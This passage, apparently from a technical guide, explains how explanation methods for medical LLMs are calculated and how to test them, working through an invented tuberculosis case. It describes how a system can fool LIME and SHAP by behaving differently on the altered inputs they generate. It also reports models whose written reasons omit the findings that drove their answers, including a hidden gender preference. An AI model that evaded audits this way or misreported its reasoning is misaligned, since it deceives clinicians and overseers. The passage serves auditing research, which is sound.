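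With no penalty and equal weight on all eight descriptions of the invented patient, the best-fitting formula starts at 0.325 and adds 0.25 each for night sweats and weight loss. These bars match the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 0.825 for the patient, where the model gave 0.7. If a description's weight is instead quartered for each finding removed, the bars shrink to 0.10 each and the prediction becomes 0.72, even though the model is the same. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that the bars do not add up to the difference from the baseline and that a new random sample of variations can produce different bars for the same patient. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting for which the fit returns exact Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

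Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations. An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers changes slightly. A plain gradient can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. For example, if n (night sweats) and w (weight loss) each run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the formula 0.2 + 0.5(n + w − nw) reproduces the probabilities in the table. The gradient for night sweats is then 0.5(1 − w), which is zero for the invented patient because she has lost weight (w = 1).

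Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For night sweats, this is the integral of 0.5(1 − α) from 0 to 1, or 0.25. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each token. The points between the baseline and the input then don't correspond to any possible text, since a patient's note cannot contain 40% of the word "cough".

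Some systems draw heat maps from attention weights, which are the proportions in which each token takes in information from other tokens during an LLM's attention step. The weights for each token add up to 1. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the calculation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q and K are lists of numbers that the model compares to set the weights, d is the length of those lists, and V holds the information that it mixes. The software can read the weights directly, so making the map takes little computation. But a large weight for "cough" shows only that the attention step took in much of the information stored at that word. That information may include night sweats, mixed in by an earlier step, and later steps may discard it. An LLM repeats the calculation many times in parallel and in sequence, so a single heat map also depends on which weights the developer selected or averaged.

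The calculations for the invented patient give the following bars. Attention is missing because the table of probabilities does not determine it.

| Method | Night sweats | Weight loss | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stated by the model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Removing one finding at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| LIME, more weight on close variations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
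| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every row except the first is a correct calculation about the same behaviour. A chart labelled only "symptom importance" therefore leaves out which calculation it shows, and the doctor needs to know that to interpret it.

### Choices that change the bars

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that developers should report theirs alongside the chart. Even when developers use only Shapley values, several of their choices affect the invented patient's bars.

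The bars depend on the baseline, which is the case the patient is compared with. In the table, a removed finding is one that the note doesn't mention. A developer could instead write "no night sweats, no weight loss", and the model might then give 0.1. The bars for night sweats and weight loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.3. If the comparison were with a patient who had already lost weight, the starting point would be 0.7 and every bar would fall to zero. Other developers use the average patient or an empty prompt. None of these baselines is wrong, but a doctor needs to know whether a bar compares her patient with a healthy person or with the average patient.

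When findings are correlated, the scores also depend on which version of SHAP is used. Suppose a different model uses only weight loss, giving 0.7 with it and 0.2 without. In the hospital's records, half of the patients have both night sweats and weight loss and half have neither, so the average prediction is 0.45. One version of SHAP fills in a missing finding with values from randomly chosen patients. For a patient with both findings, it gives weight loss 0.25 and night sweats 0. This matches how the model works, but it requires testing the model on patients with only one of the findings, who never occur in the records. Another version uses the average prediction for real patients who share the findings known so far. Every patient with night sweats has also lost weight, so knowing about the night sweats alone raises the average to 0.7. Each finding therefore gets 0.125, even though the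 model doesn't use night sweats. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the findings are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but their practical shortcuts assume independence.

With text, the developer also has to decide what counts as one input. Suppose the software in the invented case scores single words. "Sweats" has its effect without "night", but "weight" and "loss" matter only together. The Shapley value of "sweats" rises to 0.33, while "weight" and "loss" get 0.08 each, or 0.17 together. Night sweats now look twice as important as weight loss, although the model has not changed. An influence that is not on the list of inputs does not appear in the chart at all. If the letterhead of a tuberculosis clinic stays in every version of the note, its effect is counted in the baseline of 0.2 and gets no bar.

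Finally, the bars depend on which output they explain. The cough could raise the probability of asthma from 0 to 10% and lower that of viral infection from 30% to 20%, and still have no bar in the chart for tuberculosis. Naudot and colleagues scored symptoms by their effect on the answer's meaning instead of on a disease's probability. They gave lists of symptoms to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for the most likely disease, then used a second program to measure how similar in meaning each answer was to the answer for the full list. A symptom gets a high score if leaving it out changes the answer's meaning, which might happen when "tuberculosis" becomes "tuberculosis, though lymphoma is possible".

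### Disagreement and manipulation

Researchers documented many of these problems before LLMs came into wide use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about a prediction. They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely about a program that sorted news sentences by topic. When two methods each listed their 11 most important words, typically fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

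Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting charts to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A hospital's software supplier could also use an arbitrary rule to choose a chart, and the doctor would see only that one.

Two charts can disagree without either being wrong, because their methods may measure different things about the same model. Agreement is only weak evidence that the charts are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. Two methods may therefore agree because the developer trained the model to make them agree, and a reviewer would still have to check the scores against the model's behaviour.

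Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer can manipulate the charts deliberately. They started with a program that labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. LIME and SHAP test a program on altered records, and these often look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a combined program:

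e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a program that used race to judge real defendants but an irrelevant feature to judge the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The program discriminated against real defendants, yet standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important. A diagnostic system could similarly use the letterhead for ordinary notes and the symptoms for notes with gaps in them, and its SHAP chart would show only symptoms. Something similar could happen without any intent to deceive, because an LLM may respond very differently to a strangely incomplete note than to a normal one.

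*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model's training must have included such changed inputs. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which does not match the effect of removing a word. Methods that remove words fail the second, unless the developer has trained the model on text with gaps.

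In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had earlier proposed a basic check for heat maps that explain image programs. A tester replaces the program's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. This erases what the program learned, so a heat map that explains the program should change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced maps that did not depend on the parameters or the training data. These maps could look convincing because they traced the outlines of objects in the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result depends on the test images, and that one of the failing methods passes on images designed for the purpose. Failing is therefore a reason to investigate a method further, and passing does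 not prove that its scores are right.

### Applying the methods to an LLM

Calculating Shapley values takes many runs of the model. A case with three findings requires eight descriptions, but one with 20 findings requires more than a million. Naudot and colleagues reduced the number by calculating Shapley values within a small group of neighbouring symptoms at a time, but the bars are then no longer guaranteed to add up. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) instead sampled a few random orders in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, and still needed about 440 runs for each case with 21 inputs.

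Randomness in the LLM's answers can also stop the bars from adding up to the total change in probability. The Shapley calculation uses the output for "night sweats only" twice, once as the result of adding night sweats and once as the starting point for adding weight loss. If the model gives 0.7 the first time and 0.6 the second, the gains are 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, although the probability rose by only 0.5. Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the first answer and reusing it, but they acknowledge that the chart may then make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging repeated answers makes the bars vary less but does not guarantee that they add up to the total change.

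Some developers avoid the cost by explaining a different model. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) used five LLMs to screen for chronic kidney disease, mainly with records of 284 people in Bangladesh. To study which risk factors mattered, they calculated SHAP values for a separate machine-learning model they had trained on the same data. Such a chart describes the separate model, and it is informative about the LLM only to the extent that the two models respond alike when findings change.

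Even scores calculated for the right model may be only loosely related to its behaviour. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for 116 features of an LLM's internal activity, along with the measured effect of changing each feature. The sizes of the scores correlated with the sizes of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28, and a score's sign had no significant relation to the direction of the effect. Scores for symptoms in a note could be more or less accurate than these scores for internal features, but a developer can't assume that SHAP is accurate for an LLM just because its mathematics is sound.

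### Can a model state its own weights?

AlMarri and colleagues compared SHAP values with the influences stated by four small open LLMs, which predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They asked each model whether an input, such as a company's debt, had a positive, negative or neutral effect on its prediction. On average, the answers matched the direction of the SHAP values for 25% to 57% of the inputs, where random guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the models judged an input by the everyday associations of its name. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports similar mismatches for loan defaults.

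This evidence counts against the radar chart in the invented case, but not decisively. The models were small (3 to 9 billion parameters), and some predicted little better than chance. They also answered the question about each input without seeing a particular case. A model might describe its general tendencies badly but still give a fair account of one diagnosis.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports a more favourable result for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers invented characters who gave random weights to the features of a purchase, and trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed those weights. The models were never shown the weights and, because the weights were random, could not have guessed them from common sense. When asked, the models stated weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that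 the models may have learned a description of the preferences as a fact during training, and later recalled it without observing their own decisions.

For a chart, the accuracy of the weights matters more than where the model got them. A correlation of 0.54 between the reported and true weights is far better than none, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the true weights. For choices the models made from their own general beliefs, training them to report weights raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. A developer could try the same with diagnoses by estimating the true weights from the model's answers to many altered cases and training the model to report them.

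### A relay from classifier to written report

Some systems calculate attribution scores and have an LLM put them into words. *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Alzheimer's disease. The full design first estimates the gene activity of separate cell types from mixed tissue. A small neural network classifier predicts whether the patient has the disease, and Integrated Gradients scores its inputs. The software passes the predicted probability and the five most influential inputs, with their values, scores and reference ranges, to GPT-4o mini. The LLM gives a yes-or-no decision, reasons and next steps, in one version for clinicians and another for patients.

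The explanation can lose its connection with the classifier at several points.

| Step | How faithfulness could be lost | What the evaluation measured |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients scores the inputs | The baseline or the path may give misleading scores | Nothing |
| The software keeps five inputs | The remaining inputs may matter together | Nothing |
| The LLM gives its own decision | It may follow its own reasoning and not the classifier's | Raters accepted all the decisions |
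| The LLM writes the reasons | It may omit the main inputs or add others | 45% cited key features, and 17.5% had a coherent justification |

Each patient in the evaluation had 28 inputs. If the scores were nearly equal in size, the top five would account for only about 18% of the total, but a clinician could not tell this from a report that named only those five. A line giving the combined share of the other 23 would show it.

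Asking the LLM for a yes-or-no decision is a stranger choice, since the classifier has already made one. In a separate test with 100 training patients, the classifier was right 88% of the time, while GPT-4o mini was right between 48% and 74% of the time, depending on the prompt. With 50 training patients, GPT-4o mini reached 90% with the best prompt, and the classifier reached 87%. The LLM diagnoses the disease in a different way from the classifier, so when it explains the classifier's decision, it can give medical arguments that played no part in the classifier's calculation.

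Three experts rated 60 reports, half for clinicians and half for patients. They found useful next steps in 94.2% of cases and a suitable style in 76.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reports are "actionable" and "trusted", which concerns their usefulness and plausibility. The 45% for citing key features comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it concerns whether the text reflects the scores. One report for a physician cited only the patient's age, although other inputs had influenced the classifier more. Printing the five scores beside the text would let the physician notice that omission, but she would still be relying on scores that nobody had tested against the classifier.

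## Testing a chart by removing or changing patient findings

A reviewer can test a symptom chart without seeing inside the model. In a deletion test, the reviewer removes a finding from the patient description and measures how much the output changes. In a counterfactual test, the reviewer replaces a finding with a realistic alternative, such as "sleeps well, no sweating", and checks whether the output and the explanation change together. Both tests work whether the software calculated the chart's weights or the model wrote them.

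### Running the test

For the radar chart in the invented case, a reviewer could proceed as follows.

1. Turn the chart into predictions. With weights of 50, 30 and 20, removing the night sweats should have the largest effect and removing the cough the smallest. Removing anything that has no spoke, such as the letterhead, should have none.
2. Choose an output to measure, such as the share of runs in which the model names tuberculosis.
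3. Run the unaltered description many times to see how much the output varies by itself.
4. Remove or change one finding, leave the rest of the note alone, and run the new version just as many times. Do this for every item in the note, with or without a spoke.
5. Remove findings in pairs and larger groups.
6. Compare the changes with the weights, and disregard any change no larger than the variation between unaltered runs.

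The results mean little without repeated runs of the unaltered description, because the model's diagnosis can vary from run to run. Suppose the model names tuberculosis in 70% of runs, viral infection in 20% and asthma in 10%, and the cough has no effect on these shares. If the reviewer runs the description once with the cough and once without it, the two answers will differ 46% of the time, because 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46. The reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the cough had influenced the diagnosis. Even with ten runs of each version, the share of tuberculosis answers could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. With 100 runs of each, chance differences are usually below 10 points.

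### Scoring the result

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks for evaluating explanations, defines two scores that later researchers often use:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full description, r is the set of findings the explanation cites, x \ r is the description without them, and m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the cited findings should lower m substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those findings should lower m very little.

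If the reviewer counts the two longest spokes of the radar chart as cited, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, the best possible values for this model. If only the longest spoke, night sweats, counts, both scores are 0. Night sweats then look useless by comprehensiveness, because removing them doesn't change the model's output, but perfect by sufficiency, because they produce the same output on their own.

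To avoid depending on one cut-off, *ERASER* also removes larger and larger portions of the input in order of importance and averages the drops in probability. Removing none, one, two and all three of the invented patient's findings in the radar chart's order lowers the probability by 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. A random order would average 0.17, so the radar chart does better than chance. But this score uses only the order of the weights, so a chart with weights of 98, 1 and 1 would get the same 0.25. A chart that swapped night sweats and weight loss would also get 0.25.

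The comparison with a random order matters because removing words tends to damage any text. When *ERASER* tested a classifier of movie reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for randomly ranked words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of words. It ranked words by attention and gradients in seven LLMs with up to 8 billion parameters. In 18 of 56 English tests that used plain deletion, the highest-ranked words did worse than random ones. The scores also had no detectable relationship with how well the chosen words matched the words people had marked as important, which is further evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are different properties.

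*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that an explanation citing the whole input always passes a deletion test of sufficiency. A chart with a spoke for every word in the note would therefore get a perfect score without showing the doctor which words mattered.

A reviewer can correlate the lengths of the bars with the measured effects. If night sweats and weight loss each add 0.25 to a model's probability, removing the findings one at a time gives effects of 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Their correlation with the weights 50, 30 and 20 is 0.76, but assigning the same weights at random would give 0.76 one time in three. Rank agreement, which compares only the two orders, is similarly weak evidence when a chart has few bars. For the model in the invented case, all three effects are 0, so the correlation can't be calculated.

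*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correlational counterfactual test for explanations in words, which have no bars. This test improves on an earlier one that inserted a word into the input and, if the model's answer changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned the word. A model could pass the earlier test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. That test also counted a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, which can change the top answer, but ignored a rise from 1% to 49%.

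Siegel and colleagues instead measure the whole shift in the model's probabilities by the total variation distance,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change. For the invented patient, removing both night sweats and weight loss gives a distance of 0.5, provided that no other diagnosis also loses probability. The score for an explainer is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, a model had to decide whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the model's explanation mentioned it.

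Three sizes of Llama 2 scored between 0.04 and 0.41, depending on the size, the task, and whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the models did best on the earlier test but scored below 0.1 on the new one. Their explanations repeated so much of each question that they mentioned the inserted words whether or not those words had mattered. A chart that gives every finding a similar bar would fail in the same way. A reviewer could apply the test to a chart by using bar lengths in place of mentions. The distance doesn't show whether removing a finding raised or lowered the probability, so the reviewer would also have to check that. If removing night sweats raises the probability of tuberculosis, the model was counting them against the diagnosis.

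Many commercial systems return an answer without probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler version of the test that records only whether the answer changed, and reports that it predicts most of the variation in the original score. This supports using the simpler test for averages over many examples, but it can mislead on a single patient. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, describe cases in which the patient's history named a relative's disease, myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness. Removing that phrase cut one model's preference for the diagnosis by 9.5 on a logarithmic scale, yet the diagnosis stayed in first place. In another model the preference fell by only 6.1 and the diagnosis changed, so a test that recorded only answers would have missed the larger effect.

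### Findings that can replace each other

For the invented patient, removing night sweats and weight loss together lowers the probability of tuberculosis from 0.7 to 0.2, but removing any single finding leaves it at 0.7. A reviewer who removed findings only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had used none of them.

The reviewer can also start from a description with no findings and add one. Comparing the results of the two procedures distinguishes the three models, which was not possible with Shapley values.

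| How the model uses night sweats and weight loss | Change when night sweats are removed | Change when night sweats are added to an empty description | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each adds 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| The model needs both | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The last column shows how much the joint effect of the two findings differs from the sum of their separate effects:

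I = v(both) − v(night sweats) − v(weight loss) + v(neither)

For the model in the invented case, this is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5. The negative sign shows that the findings overlap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the same structure inside a model, where either of two components can switch on the output. An account that names only one component matches the model's ordinary outputs as well as one that names only the other, so the paper recommends reporting that either is enough, which a radar chart cannot show.

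Liao and colleagues looked for such interactions in five open LLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 patients from DDXPlus, the synthetic dataset that Kang and colleagues also used, selected eight findings for each, and ran the models on every combination of those findings. They calculated the effects of single findings, pairs and groups of three. Single findings accounted for only 18% of the total strength of the effects. Together with pairs, they accounted for 46%.

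Five medical reviewers examined 130 of the stronger effects and judged 111 to be medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid effects, "no recent travel" increased the model's support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Testing findings one at a time would have caught none of the 11, and testing them in pairs would have caught four. This comparison somewhat favors the larger test, because the researchers drew the 130 effects from its results. Still, it shows that deleting findings one at a time can miss errors that a doctor would want to know about.

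Many interactions between findings are valid. For example, evidence for pneumonia can reasonably make a model less likely to diagnose asthma, and a second sign of the same disease can reasonably add little to the first. Interactions should therefore be checked against medical knowledge, since only some of them indicate a fault.

### Do models ignore most of the findings they cite?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a deletion test to check how LLMs explained their answers to medical exam questions. They gave six LLMs 150 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. The models wrote their reasoning, listed the clinical concepts they said were behind their choice, and gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers then removed one cited concept at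 a time from the question and asked it again. They counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met that standard. The average was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Among the types of concept, symptoms had the lowest rate (19.2%) and anatomical findings had the highest (31.8%). The more consistently a model answered a question in repeated runs, the fewer of its cited concepts were causal (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language, so neither accuracy nor agreement shows that an explanation is faithful.

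That conclusion may be right, but redundant evidence would produce much the same results. The model in the invented case would score 0 out of 3 because no single deletion changes its answer, even though it relies on two of the findings. Exam questions often contain several clues to one answer, so a model that recognises them all is likely to answer correctly, and removing any one clue will rarely change its answer. The effect of difficulty fits this account, as MiniMax-M2.5, one of the models, changed its answer after 3.5% of deletions on easy questions and 38% on hard ones. The test also ignores any effect too small to change the answer. If removing a finding lowered the probability of tuberculosis from 0.7 to 0.45, but tuberculosis was still the most likely diagnosis, the finding would count as unused.

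Random changes in the answers bias the test in the opposite direction, by making unused concepts look causal. Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they asked the same question again without deleting anything, but their other measurements allow a rough substitute. They ran each unaltered question ten times and recorded the share of runs that gave the same answer. If that share is 92%, two runs of the question will disagree at least 8% of the time. They also tested whether the answer stayed the same when the question was paraphrased in ways meant to keep every clinical detail.

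| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Unaltered repeats that would disagree (at least) | Paraphrases that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |

For OpenBioLLM, deleting a cited concept changed the answer hardly more often than repeating the question would have, and less often than rewording it would have. For MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1, deletions changed the answer far more often than the estimates for repeats and paraphrases, which suggests that many of the deleted concepts influenced the answer. Both comparisons are approximate, because the repeats used a setting that makes answers fairly random, the deletion runs may have used a different setting, and some paraphrases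 may have lost information. In the published example, the paraphrase replaces a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and the answer changes.

Random variation could also explain part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers, and part of the correlation with consistency. A model that gives two options similar probabilities will often switch between them, with or without a deletion, and will also be wrong more often. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 90% of deletions changed the answer on MedGemma's least consistent questions, while picking at random among five options would change it 80% of the time. But MedGemma was rarely inconsistent, so the 90% figure probably comes from very few questions.

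In the worked example, the newborn has a heart defect as well as the small jaw and cleft palate, and GPT-4o mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts, including hypoparathyroidism and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Bolla and colleagues count both as causal because the answer changed when they removed them. But both are the model's own conclusions and neither appears in the case as quoted, so there was nothing in the patient's description to remove. The changed answers must have come from chance or from some other edit. Hypoparathyroidism means low parathyroid hormone, so an edit meant to remove it could even have deleted the chosen answer from the list of options.

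The figure of 23.3% shows that removing one cited concept usually left the answer unchanged, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of cited concepts that the models used. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues in place, and recommend that future work remove several concepts together. A control with unaltered questions would be just as valuable. Even with these changes, a changed answer would not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful, as Jiang and colleagues note.

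### Estimating the effect of each finding

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with random variation by collecting 50 answers to every version of a question. They used a helper LLM, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else intact. They then calculated two numbers for each concept. Its causal effect is the average, over the rewritten versions, of

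D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

where P(y) and P′(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the change. This is zero if the answers do not shift. If the only possible answers were "tuberculosis" and "something else", a fall in the probability of tuberculosis from 0.7 to 0.2 would give 0.53. The other number is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts.

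Even 50 answers give an imprecise estimate of one concept's effect, so the researchers used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates many related quantities together. They assumed that concepts of the same type, such as clinical tests, have effects of roughly similar size throughout the set of questions. This makes the estimates steadier, but can pull the estimate for an unusual concept towards the average for its type.

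They tested three models on 30 MedQA questions about patients.

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

All three scores are positive, so concepts with larger effects tended to appear more often in the explanations. The intervals are too wide to tell which model was most faithful, and all three models are old as of 2026.

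The results for individual questions are more informative. One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice and is "alert and oriented" in the emergency department, and asks for the best long-term treatment. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status, although it had by far the largest effect, 0.32. Removing it changed Claude's preferred answer from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Considering whether a patient is alert may be medically reasonable, but a doctor who read the explanation would think that vital signs had mattered and mental status had not. On another question, about a patient's imaging findings, the two GPT models scored 0.95 and 0.85, so how well a model explains its answers can vary from question to question.

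Redundancy also affects this method. In the cheerleader's case, removing the word "anorexic" had an effect of 0.04 or less in all three models, even though the question was about treating anorexia. Matton and colleagues suggest that the models could still infer the illness from her refusal of meals and her belief that she is fat. Replacing a finding is less vulnerable to this redundancy than removing it, because the model can read the new value instead of guessing the old one. In a test outside medicine, GPT-3.5 chose a female candidate over a male one for a nursing job in 74% of runs. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the one who was now a woman in 70% of runs. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

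Matton and colleagues did not replace findings in the medical questions because they could not easily judge how a new value should affect the diagnosis. For example, it is hard to say whether a small change in a measure of how well the heart pumps should matter. They also checked 50 of the edited medical questions by hand and found errors in 10%, such as a finding that the helper model had changed in one place but not elsewhere.

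*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors in systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system judges a patient ineligible, an LLM makes the smallest edits to the patient's record that would remove the stated obstacles. Another LLM checks that the edits address those obstacles, leave unrelated facts alone, create no new obstacles and make clinical sense. If the stated obstacles were the system's real reasons, it should now accept the patient. A reviewer of the tuberculosis display could similarly edit night sweats and weight loss together, which would also address the redundancy between them.

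In the cheerleader's case, the explanation omits her mental status, which influenced the model's answer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits an influence, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. They address incompleteness by deleting from the input every concept that the explanation leaves out, then running the model again. On general-knowledge questions with a misleading hint, this raised the correlation between concepts' effects on the answer and their mention in the explanation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method makes the answer fit the explanation, instead of finding a better explanation for the original answer. This is useful if the omitted influence is medically irrelevant, such as a clinic's letterhead, but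 in the cheerleader's case it would delete her mental status, which a doctor might want the model to consider.

### Unnatural inputs

Like LIME and SHAP, deletion tests use incomplete notes, which may be unlike the text the model was trained on. A common objection is that the probability of tuberculosis may then drop because the text is unusual rather than because evidence is missing.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a partial reply. For the model as it stands, the change in input must have caused the drop, because nothing else changed. A different model, trained on incomplete notes, might have reacted differently.

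Hase and colleagues still think that another form of the objection is correct. People expect a finding's weight to reflect what the model learned about that finding from its training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random initial values of the model's parameters. A long bar could reflect such an accident, and readers would then misinterpret it even though the test measured a real effect. Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on texts with most of the words removed. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. Developers can use this method, but a hospital that buys a finished system has to test the model as it is.

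A hospital can remove findings in more than one way. Basu and Chakraborty either deleted words or replaced them with words from other texts. In one test, Llama 3.2 judged how two sentences were related, and attention weights supplied the explanation. The highlighted words beat 86% of random selections under deletion but only 43% under replacement, so the same explanation looked faithful by one method and worse than chance by the other. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was about 77% with both methods, which is much better evidence that the highlighted words mattered. Switching methods moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the researchers' threshold for positive evidence.

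When Liao and colleagues replaced findings in patients' notes with "not specified" instead of leaving a gap, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen 2.5. Most of BioMistral's apparent errors therefore depended on how they had removed the findings. The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidate diagnoses. Reviewers confirmed 55% of an initial set of 300 suspicious interactions as errors, compared with 80% of the 120 that persisted through all these changes.

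Findings recorded as absent need particular care, because a bar labelled "no chest pain" could refer to either of two edits. Deleting the phrase from the note removes information about chest pain, while changing it to "chest pain" adds a symptom. These edits can have very different effects.

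## Testing the written reasoning that accompanies the chart

Many diagnostic displays put a paragraph of reasoning beside the chart, and the chart's numbers may come from that paragraph. In the invented case, the model might write, "Night sweats and weight loss suggest a chronic infection. The cough points to the lungs, so tuberculosis is most likely." When the software then prompts it to rate the findings, it generates 50, 30 and 20 from text that includes those sentences. A second LLM could instead read the sentences and assign the weights. In both designs, a finding that influenced the diagnosis but is missing from the paragraph will probably get no spoke, while one that the model mentioned only because doctors usually do can get a long spoke.

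Developers often take a model's written reasoning at face value. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, a small sample. One medical example they discuss is the paper on DiagnosisGPT, the system built around stated confidence.

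### Editing, cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The best-known tests of written reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A tester lets the model write its reasoning, alters the text, and has the model answer from the altered version.

| Alteration | Reasoning the model receives in the invented case | Result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
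|---|---|---|
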